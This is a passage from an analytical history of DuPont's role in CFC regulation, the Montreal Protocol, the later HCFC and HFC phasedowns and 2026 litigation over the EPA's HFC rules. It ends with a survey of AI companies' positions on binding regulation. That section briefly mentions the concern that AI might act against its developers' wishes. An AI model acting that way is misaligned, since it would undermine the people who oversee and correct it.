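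EEC governments had to agree on a common position, and they started late. The European Commission first proposed taking part in the negotiations on 20 November 1986, according to EU Monitor's *Proposal for a Council Decision Authorizing the Commission to Participate* (1986). A small committee, made up of the countries holding the previous, current and next six-month terms of the rotating presidency, drafted each position. Haas says this committee could support stricter controls when Britain was not on it, which was the case from July 1987. Britain could still block a decision in the full group of environment ministers, which worked by consensus.

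Not every large producing country was reluctant. Haas cites a May 1987 Nature article that described West Germany, the home of Hoechst, as working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, a more ambitious goal than anything DuPont had proposed.

Negotiators now disagreed about the timing of the cuts as well as their size. A draft text circulated by UNEP required a 50% cut but left open whether countries would have eight or ten years to make it. The United States wanted eight years. Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Commission had all opposed cuts of more than 20%.

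### What the treaty required

The final conference ran from 14 to 16 September 1987 in Montreal. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists 55 participating states and the EEC. The Alliance, DuPont's Canadian company and the European chemical and aerosol federations sent observers, as did Greenpeace and other environmental groups.

Contemporary accounts differ on the number of signatories. According to the official record in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), 24 states and the EEC signed on 16 September. They included the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France and West Germany. China took part in the conference but did not sign that day, and India attended only as an observer. The Soviet Union signed in December.

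#### The schedule of cuts

The treaty covered CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, CFC-114 and CFC-115. It set limits on each country's production and consumption as a share of its 1986 level:

| Twelve-month periods starting from | Consumption | Production | Production with the extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 50% | 65% |

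Producers could use the extra allowance only to supply developing countries that had joined the treaty, or when one member transferred production to another for efficiency. The transfers mattered to companies with plants in several countries, because as total output fell, a company might want to close an underused plant and make the same quantity elsewhere.

The 50% limit would apply unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of the members' total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep it in place. Reagan had chosen this automatic cut, but he wanted it about two years earlier.

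Starting in 1992, the treaty also froze consumption of halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It did not restrict CFC-22, the substitute that DuPont and others already sold in large quantities.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years, provided they stayed below that level. Another clause let a country add the output of plants it was already building to its 1986 production figure, if national law had provided for them before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new factories.

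#### How countries counted production and consumption

The limits applied to what each country made and traded, not to what escaped into the air. The treaty defined consumption as:

production + imports − exports

Countries had to multiply each chemical's tonnage by its ozone depleting potential, a measure of how much it harms the ozone layer compared with the same weight of CFC-11. The potential was 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. The limit applied to the total, so a country that made 10,000 fewer tonnes of CFC-113 could make 8,000 more tonnes of CFC-12. Producers could therefore cut the products that were easiest to replace or earned the least.

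EEC figures show why the treaty limited both production and consumption. In 1986 EEC countries made about 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, used 259,000 and exported 111,000. Under a limit on production alone, European companies could have kept supplying their home customers for years by exporting less. Importing countries would have faced shortages, and producers that exported little could not have done this. Under a limit on consumption alone, producers could have made as much as they liked for export.

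Counting only these two chemicals, the two limits required the EEC to cut its consumption to about 130,000 tonnes and its production to about 186,000 tonnes by 1998–99. With the extra allowance, it could produce up to about 242,000 tonnes.

The 1986 base year also protected existing producers. A country that had made no CFCs in 1986 could not start a large industry after joining unless it qualified for one of the exceptions. A company in a producing country could increase its share only within a shrinking national total.

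#### Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty would have failed if production had simply moved to countries that did not join. It therefore made staying outside expensive:

- Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
- From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. Each tonne it sold them would use up part of its domestic allowance.
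- From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members at all.
- Within three years, members were to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They would then ban imports of those products from non-members, although a member that objected to the list could opt out.
- Within five years, they were to decide whether they could also restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

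Members also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to give no new subsidies for exporting CFC plants to them. A non-member could avoid the import restrictions if a meeting of the members found that it was following the treaty's limits.

These rules dealt with the problem that American producers had faced in 1978. A company based in a country that had not joined the treaty could still undercut DuPont there and in other non-member countries, but it would lose access to most of the world's richest markets. As more countries joined, it would have fewer places to sell.

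#### When the treaty took effect

The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if, by then, the Vienna Convention was in force and at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified the treaty. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after these conditions were met.

The consumption requirement meant that the treaty would not bind one large group of users while leaving most of the others free. Companies that reported to the American chemical industry's trade association made about 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. The EEC's consumption equaled about 35% of that amount, and American plants made about 32% of it. These figures leave out some producers, including the Soviet Union, so the true shares of world consumption were probably lower. Even so, the treaty would have had little chance of taking effect on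 time without both the EEC and the United States.

The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol in April 1988. Seven EEC countries ratified it together on 16 December, and all twelve had ratified it by 30 December, in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

In December 1987, about a month after a court-ordered deadline for a final decision, the EPA proposed domestic limits that copied the treaty's and would take effect only if the treaty did. Lee Thomas, the head of the agency, said that if the United States acted alone, other countries might decide they did not need to join. He had earlier called for a 95% cut but now thought 50% was enough to maintain the ozone layer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

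Fay expected the rules to double CFC prices and cost the industry $5.5 billion by 2010, but he was pleased that the EPA had "stuck closely to the international accord". The American industry had failed to prevent a 50% cut, but it had avoided stricter rules at home that its foreign competitors would not face.

### How much difference DuPont made

Falkner credits DuPont alone with breaking up the industry's united front, and also writes that the treaty's success owed a great deal to the change in corporate attitudes. But the Alliance came out in support of international limits before DuPont did, and the two worked so closely together that their effects are almost impossible to separate. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened if the whole American industry, with DuPont as its most powerful member, had kept opposing international limits.

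In 1986, only the American producers dropped the industry's shared opposition to regulation. European producers accepted a loose cap a few months later, though Atochem held out longer. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that DuPont's argument influenced the Europeans. The European producers also had other reasons to move, including pressure from their own governments and the possibility of American trade restrictions.

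The strongest evidence against DuPont's importance is that governments overruled it on the main issue in 1987. DuPont wanted a limit and opposed large cuts. The State Department and the EPA wanted large cuts and got half of what they first proposed. If American policy had depended on DuPont's consent, Reagan would probably have chosen a freeze. France also signed despite Atochem's opposition, which suggests that a large producer could not veto the treaty.

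However, DuPont may have mattered more for the freeze than for the cuts. Every agency on the Domestic Policy Council supported the freeze, including the Interior and Commerce departments, which opposed much of the rest. By then, so did American industry. If the Alliance's members had still been telling Congress and the White House that any new limit would ruin them, Hodel's group might well have fought the freeze too. The argument would then have been about whether to have a treaty at all, and a 50% cut would have been much harder to win.

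Silence from DuPont would have damaged the negotiations less than active opposition. If the company had made no statement in September 1986 and done nothing to stop a treaty, the EPA would still have faced the lawsuit, the State Department would probably have sought deep cuts, and the Toronto Group's other members would have supported them. Negotiators would have lacked DuPont's estimate of when substitutes would be ready, but they could have obtained similar estimates from others. A treaty in 1987 would still have been likely, perhaps with weaker or later cuts.

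Reagan was still undecided on 18 June 1987, and only two agencies supported the automatic second cut. If DuPont and the Alliance had fought the treaty as hard as they fought the EPA in 1980, a campaign by hundreds of companies could have persuaded him to settle for a freeze, or to make any cuts depend on a later vote. It could also have strengthened the European governments that wanted a weaker agreement. But the threat of American rules would have remained, and it gave even a reluctant administration a reason to negotiate.

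Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced both the American government and DuPont, and that this changed the situation facing other governments and companies. On this view, DuPont helped spread the pressure for controls but did not start it. The order of events fits this view, since the scientific assessment, the lawsuit and the EPA's calls for deep cuts all came before DuPont's statement.

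Governments would therefore probably have agreed to limit CFCs by the end of the 1980s without DuPont's support. Soon after they signed the treaty, new measurements from Antarctica strengthened the evidence against CFCs, which would have revived the talks had the talks stalled. It is much less certain that governments would have agreed to a 50% cut in September 1987 without DuPont. As a rough judgement, its support may have raised the chance of that agreement by 10 or 20 percentage points compared with silence, and by more compared with opposition. No one can calculate these numbers from a single case, but they fit the evidence better than claims that DuPont decided the outcome or made no difference.

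## From a cap to a phaseout, and the next generation of chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont could have gone on making CFCs indefinitely at about half its 1986 volume. Six months after governments signed the treaty, the company announced that it would stop making them altogether, though its chairman had refused a request to do so twenty days earlier.

### Twenty days in March 1988

The evidence against CFCs had become much stronger the previous autumn. Starting in August 1987, two research aircraft flew 25 missions over Antarctica and found chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, reported in May 1988 that the debate over the cause of the ozone hole had ended and that scientists who had argued for natural causes had conceded.

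By November 1987, members of Congress wanted a stronger treaty. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs.

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused on 4 March. In his letter, which *Du Pont* quotes, he stood by the company's 1975 pledge but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that no one could yet measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. That claim was hard to defend for Antarctica, where the aircraft results had been public for months, but more reasonable for the rest of the world, where researchers still disagreed about how much ozone had been lost.

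The Ozone Trends Panel reported on that question on 15 March. NASA had set up the panel in October 1986 with NOAA, WMO and other bodies, after satellite data seemed to show the world losing about 1% of its ozone a year. More than 100 scientists took part, reanalysing nearly all the original measurements instead of just reviewing published papers.

They found that the satellite figure was much too high. The instruments depended on a plate that had deteriorated in orbit, and earlier researchers had misjudged how fast. But ground stations showed a smaller loss that remained after the panel allowed for the solar cycle and other natural variation. Between 1969 and 1986, ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 30 and 64 degrees north, where most Americans, Europeans and Japanese live. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, while most models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0%.

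Total ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by more than 50%, and ozone at some heights between 15 and 20 kilometres had fallen by 95%. The panel concluded that the weight of evidence strongly pointed to man-made chlorine. It was more cautious about the northern losses, which it thought CFCs and other gases might explain "wholly, or in part". Falkner writes that the panel had no conclusive evidence that CFCs destroy ozone. That is reasonable for the northern hemisphere but understates the Antarctic finding.

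Mack McFarland, one of the two DuPont scientists behind the 1986 review, was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Joe Steed told the head of the Freon division that the stratosphere would recover only if almost all CFC production ended. Senior managers agreed in less than a week, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, and DuPont announced its decision on 24 March. McFarland presumably knew much of what the panel had found when Heckert wrote his letter, but he may not have been free to tell his employer.

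The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted in April that DuPont had not said when it would stop. By August the company was aiming to eliminate CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

### Whether the decision was already made

DuPont official Dwight Bedsole told Congress that no one had discussed money that week. A Harvard Business School case study treated March 1988 as a sharp turning point for the company. Maxwell and Briscoe disagree. They think DuPont had known since 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, so the announcement only sped up a change already under way. Mike Harris of ICI took a similar view at the time: "It's been quite clear that ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around."

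Even if Bedsole's statement is true, we learn little from it, because managers who had been planning for substitutes for eighteen months had no need to ask in March what giving up CFCs would cost. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, at below-average margins, and the treaty was already due to halve production. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's officials also expected the panel's findings to lead to faster regulation. If so, the company was giving up only the sales that regulators would still have allowed, and it had not yet said when it would stop making them.

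However, Heckert's letter counts against the view that DuPont had already decided in 1986 to leave the CFC business. If it had, it could have offered the senators a distant date and taken the credit. DuPont was also earning more from CFCs, with profits 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986, according to an analyst who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor. Most likely, DuPont chose its direction in 1986 but expected to take 20 or 30 years over it, and the panel's report persuaded its managers that they would not get that long. If so, the science did determine the timing, partly because of what it implied about future regulation.

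### American companies and the EPA

Within weeks, in April 1988, fifteen makers of foam food packaging promised to stop using the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year. Environmental groups and schoolchildren had been campaigning against the foam boxes used by fast-food chains. The EPA helped by getting quick approval for HCFC-22 as a temporary replacement, and the environmental groups agreed to end their campaign, according to Andersen and colleagues. By August, two other American CFC producers, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, had said they would leave the business, but they gave no dates.

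Lee Thomas, head of the EPA, said DuPont's announcement sent an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could soon be available. In September he called for a complete phaseout, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major policy change.

Many of DuPont's customers were less pleased. Their existing equipment still needed CFCs, and refrigerator makers had been planning to meet a new energy-efficiency law with better CFC-based insulation. Joseph McGuire, of the air-conditioning manufacturers' trade association, expected other companies to make CFCs if DuPont stopped and hoped governments would keep the treaty's required cut at 50%.

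If McGuire was right, DuPont's withdrawal alone would have done little for the ozone layer, because other producers would have taken over its business. Falkner still thinks that corporate decisions, above all DuPont's, did more than any scientific or political development to put a full phaseout on the agenda. That overstates their role, since lawmakers had been asking for a stronger treaty since November 1987 and the Trends Panel reported before DuPont's decision. But once the largest producer had said that the world could do without CFCs, it was much harder for anyone else in the industry to call a phaseout impossible.

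### Hoechst and the European Community

Hoechst, West Germany's largest CFC maker, played a similar part in Europe. Greenpeace and other groups began campaigning against it in late 1987. Hoechst responded by setting up Europe's first recycling system for CFC refrigerants, but still criticised proposals for stricter rules. In December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut in CFCs, and Hoechst then said it would support an eventual phaseout. It committed to stopping production by 1999. In April 1989 it moved the date to 1995, and Solvay, the country's only other producer, adopted the same target.

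Falkner doubts that campaigning alone can explain this, because Hoechst decided before the protests peaked in the summer of 1989, when activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant. But the campaign was more than a year old by December 1988, so the dates don't rule it out. He also notes that CFCs accounted for about 0.5% of Hoechst's annual turnover of DM 40 billion, or some DM 200 million, and that the company was moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialities. It therefore had little reason to accept bad publicity for such a small business.

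Hoechst's conduct also resembles DuPont's in 1986. Hoechst changed its position when strict rules at home began to look likely, then asked its government to seek the same rules for its competitors. Hoechst and Solvay wanted reductions across Europe, so that producers would compete on equal terms, and support for developing substitutes.

The West German government adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95% by 1995 and pressed the rest of the European Community (EC) to do the same. The European Commission suggested 1997, while Britain, France and Spain preferred 2000. In March 1989 the EC agreed to end CFCs by 2000 and to try for an earlier date. President George H. W. Bush announced a similar American goal the next day, provided safe substitutes were available.

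Falkner credits Hoechst's change of strategy with far-reaching political effects. Only the December 1988 announcement can have influenced the EC's decision, because the company set its 1995 target a month after that decision. In the treaty negotiations, however, the target undercut ICI and Elf Atochem, which wanted a slower phaseout.

### The London amendments and the race to an earlier date

Governments met in Helsinki in 1989 and issued a non-binding declaration in favour of a phaseout. By then UNEP had appointed expert panels to advise on changes to the treaty, and the panel that assessed technology included people from industry. That panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Falkner thinks companies had their greatest influence here, because governments depended on them to say what was technically possible.

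In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with a 50% cut by 1995. The EC had asked for 1997, but the United States and Japan held out for 2000, and DuPont doubted that a complete phaseout by 1997 was possible. The members also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two chlorine-containing solvents, although the chemical industry lobbied against including methyl chloroform.

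Developing countries were the other difficulty. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use elsewhere was growing fast, and many poorer countries did not see why they should pay for a problem others had caused. The members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. They also promised to help with access to technology but rejected any requirement for companies to license it, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their new processes.

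After London, the phaseout dates quickly moved earlier. In January 1990 DuPont had testified that ending CFCs by 1 July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 DuPont chose 1996 as its own phaseout date, citing new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. Four months later President Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Speeds Plan to Avert Ozone Harm* (1992).

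| Announced | By whom | End of CFC production or use |
|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | DuPont | No date; 2000 by that August |
| December 1988 | Hoechst | 1999 |
| March 1989 | EC | 2000, or earlier if possible |
| March 1989 | United States | 2000, if safe substitutes were available |
| April 1989 | Hoechst and Solvay | 1995 |
| June 1990 | Treaty members, in London | 2000 |
| October 1991 | DuPont | 1996 |
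| February 1992 | United States | End of 1995 |
| November 1992 | Treaty members, in Copenhagen | 1996 for most CFCs |

In 1994, Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. DuPont planned to stop that year too, but American carmakers were only then introducing air conditioners that used HFC-134a, and 140 million cars on the road still needed CFC-12 for repairs. The US government, afraid of angering car owners, asked DuPont to keep producing for another year.

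These deadlines applied to rich countries, while developing countries could keep using CFCs until 2010. *Du Pont* criticises the company for a 1992 advertisement that promised to end sales only in the "US and other developed countries".

### Sharing the tests and competing on the products

The dates could be made earlier partly because CFC makers had agreed to share the slowest part of the work, which was testing the new chemicals. In late 1987 and early 1988 they created two joint programmes. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) studied whether the chemicals were poisonous, and the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) studied what happened to them in the environment. Thirteen producers from around the world were founding members, and by the mid-1990s there were seventeen members.

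A cancer study of HFC-134a should produce the same result whichever company pays for it, so if each producer had run its own, they would all have spent several years and a great deal of money learning the same thing. Sharing the work also let them hire the most respected scientists and present regulators everywhere with one set of results. Through AFEAS, producers that had spent years questioning the science also helped publish the World Meteorological Organization's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988).

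The companies did not share everything, because methods for making a chemical cheaply and in quantity were worth keeping secret. A DuPont spokeswoman called the contest "a very hot competitive race into the market". Some smaller alliances did go further than testing. Atochem and Allied-Signal, for example, researched a range of substitutes together. In 1988 observers did not expect anyone to make HFC-134a commercially before 1993, but a year later DuPont was aiming for 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

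Customers helped too. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was selling it in quantity, carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt it as soon as they could get it. Andersen and colleagues think the announcement gave producers the confidence to build plants earlier than the treaty required.

The producers invested in different chemicals. DuPont, Elf Atochem and Italy's Montedison expanded HCFCs and developed HFCs at the same time. ICI made more HCFCs in its existing plants but put its new investment into HFCs, and it urged the British government to support an early switch. Those decisions later affected the treaty. In the mid-1980s Americans had pressed reluctant Europeans to restrict CFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted early limits on HCFCs, while the United States and France, home to the two largest HCFC producers, resisted.

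### What became of DuPont's market

DuPont never expected to replace every tonne of CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it assumed that foreign aerosol makers would switch to other propellants, as American ones had, that some foam makers would also switch away, and that recycled CFCs would supply much of the existing cooling equipment. DuPont expected higher prices to make up for the lost volume.

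The aerosol forecast was right. European CFC makers first offered HCFC-22, which spray-can companies could have adopted with few changes. But Johnson Wax and others began advertising "ozone friendly" cans, and within two years of the treaty most of the European industry had switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs once a factory had paid for the conversion.

The electronics market turned out worse for DuPont than the company had expected. CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, was the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Chemical companies warned that it would be the hardest CFC to replace, and U.S. military specifications required CFC solvents. DuPont planned to develop a new solvent to replace it.

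Companies that used CFC-113 did not wait to replace it. An environmental manager at one large electronics company explained, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning method that worked as well as CFC-113. Other companies found ways to solder circuit boards that made cleaning unnecessary. Several of them formed a cooperative with the EPA to spread the new methods, and members told their suppliers they would stop buying parts made with ozone-depleting chemicals. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

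This shows a weakness in DuPont's reasoning that customers would tolerate expensive substitutes because CFCs were a small part of their costs. CFCs were also a small part of the cost of making circuit boards, but electronics companies were good at redesigning their processes and had few ties to the chemical industry. Customers are willing to pay more for a chemical that is a small part of their costs, but they can still find something better.

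Refrigeration followed DuPont's plan more closely. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers worked closely with the CFC producers and mostly waited for them to supply a replacement. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990 before declining. Manufacturers then moved to HCFCs and HFCs, as DuPont had hoped.

German household refrigerators were the exception. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs or HFCs. The big German manufacturers campaigned against the technology, which Greenpeace called Greenfreeze, until the publicity turned against them. They then adopted it themselves, and by 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the German household market. Hoechst, which had led Europe out of CFCs, lost much of the market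 it had expected for HFC-134a. Greenfreeze did not catch on in the United States, where safety rules kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest switched to different technologies, stopped leaks or disappeared. If that share applied to tonnage, and substitutes sold for five times the price of CFCs, the producers' revenue would be about 75% of what it had been (0.15 × 5). At three times the price it would be 45%, and at ten times it would be 150%. The calculation is crude because it leaves out costs and the later growth of air conditioning, but it suggests that producers could not be sure of a large gain from the new market.

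DuPont also kept less of the profit from scarce CFCs than it might have, because Congress imposed a tax that took part of the extra revenue. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large producers still benefited from the treaty, but they give no profit figures for DuPont's substitutes.

### The dispute over HCFCs

DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. These substitutes still did some damage to ozone, and by 1988 scientists were warning that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable too. Environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs.

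DuPont's officials replied that HFCs and other alternatives would not be available in large enough quantities. They said that even the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in substitutes, so customers would keep using CFCs for longer. In 1990, Bedsole urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use.

This argument had some merit. A factory takes years to pay for itself, and a customer who fears that a replacement will be banned may well stay with the original. But DuPont had an obvious interest in the outcome, and electronics companies were then showing how quickly users could do without its products. Its argument was also much like the one it had used to defend CFCs in the 1970s.

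Congress limited HCFCs in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which included an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont had accepted rules for the most damaging HCFCs but kept defending others, such as HCFC-123, which does less than 2% as much harm to ozone as CFC-12.

It did better in the treaty talks. In London, governments agreed only on a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen in 1992 they made the limits binding, but the American delegation won an exception until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings. In 1995 governments kept 2020 as the main date for industrialised countries, with another ten years for servicing old equipment. An expert panel had advised that ending use by 2015 was technically feasible but too expensive, because much of the equipment would last past then. Governments tightened the schedule in 2007, largely because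 HCFCs also warm the climate.

### HFCs, the Kigali Amendment and the AIM Act

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they seemed to solve the ozone problem, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. By the early 1990s, just as carmakers were adopting HFC-134a, some car executives already worried that regulators might eventually object to it.

McFarland also took part in the campaign to restrict HFCs. In 2009, he and other scientists, led by Guus Velders, published a paper estimating how much warming the world could avoid by cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Andersen, a co-author, credits the paper with motivating the Kigali Amendment, in which the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to phase HFCs down.

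By then DuPont had become more willing to support climate rules in general. It told Congress that it had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 72% between 1990 and 2004, and had helped found a group of companies and environmental organisations that wanted a mandatory national programme.

DuPont also had new products to sell. It and its American competitor Honeywell had developed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), refrigerants that break down quickly in the air and so cause little warming. State of the Planet's *Climate Change and the Complexity of Science*, written before the Kigali agreement, noted that Dow, DuPont and Honeywell were already patenting replacements for HFCs, and argued that diplomacy becomes possible once the technology exists. DuPont supported bringing HFCs into the treaty. In 2015 it spun off its refrigerants business as Chemours. Chemours and Honeywell both backed the Kigali Amendment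 and the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which requires the United States to cut HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036.

Profit is a more convincing explanation here than it was in 1986. DuPont had no adequate replacement for CFC-12 in cars when it asked for a limit on CFCs, but the American producers had patented HFC replacements before Kigali. Rules against HFCs would push customers towards products that only a few companies could make. The companies may also have feared stricter national rules, so the fact that they patented replacements first doesn't prove that profit was decisive.

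The producers' support did not extend to coolants they didn't sell, and a decade or more after Greenfreeze they were still trying to make sure that the next refrigerant was one of theirs. Some alternatives, such as hydrocarbons and carbon dioxide, need no patented fluorinated chemical. Chemours asked the Trump administration's EPA to help it promote HFOs over natural coolants that cause far less warming, according to SEJ's *DuPont Spinoff Chemours Lobbied EPA to Stave Off Greener Coolants*.

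By 2026 the American government was less keen on HFC rules than much of the industry. In 2023 the EPA had set deadlines for different kinds of equipment to stop using the most powerful HFCs. In May 2026 it relaxed some of these deadlines, giving certain industries five more years, and said the change would relieve businesses of a burden. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* that the change for grocery refrigeration provoked a backlash from American manufacturers.

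In June three trade groups representing distributors and contractors challenged parts of the new rule in court. The distributors' group called departing from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). NRDC, which had sued the EPA over CFCs in 1984, brought its own case. In July 18 states, Washington DC and New York City also sued (SEJ, 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*).

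The AIM Act itself remains in force. Kurt (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that sought to curb the EPA's powers under the Act, leaving in place a ruling in the agency's favour. Manufacturers that had already invested in new equipment were presumably reluctant to compete with cheaper old models for another five years.

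## What leading AI developers have said and done about binding rules, 2023 to December 2026

In its 1986 statement, DuPont supported a treaty but promised nothing about its own output. Much of what AI developers have said about regulation is just as open-ended. Executives give up very little when they call for regulation in general terms. Voluntary restraint requires a company to give up more, but the company can reverse it. Support for a specific bill with penalties means more, and it was rare before 2025.

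The five companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI.

### Calls for licences and the fight over SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The promises carried no penalties. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended to the same subcommittee that powerful models be tested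 and audited, though he warned that the science of testing them was young. Congress passed no law requiring licences or tests.

California came closer to binding rules in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models follow written safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

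OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should handle these risks instead of the states. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without endorsing the bill. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI's position on SB 1047 was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But no federal bill was close to passing, so in practice the alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

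By March 2025 the companies were asking for less regulation. After an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Axios (2025) described an industry that had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies it needed to grow and beat China.

### The transparency laws and the campaign money

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

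Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three laws and helped to pass them. In 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards in place of California's own, but by June 2026 it listed all three laws among the state efforts it supported (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

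The companies and their executives also spent money on opposing sides in elections. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI regulation, and gave it tens of millions of dollars. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

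Brockman's donations are personal and don't commit OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was endorsing New York's law while Brockman, its president, helped pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. In 2026 the company also backed a state bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from some liability if their systems caused critical harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known voluntary commitment. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to keep its models' risks at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

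Anthropic justified this by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

That is a good argument for binding rules, which would hold everyone to the same standard. It is also a reason to discount voluntary pledges, including Anthropic's later ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the commitment before it became hard to keep.

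### The June 2026 proposals

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, along with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. In it, he explained why the company had asked only for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024 it expected that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or act against its developers' wishes, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for a better law later.

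By June he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency".

He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model. Under Anthropic's proposal:

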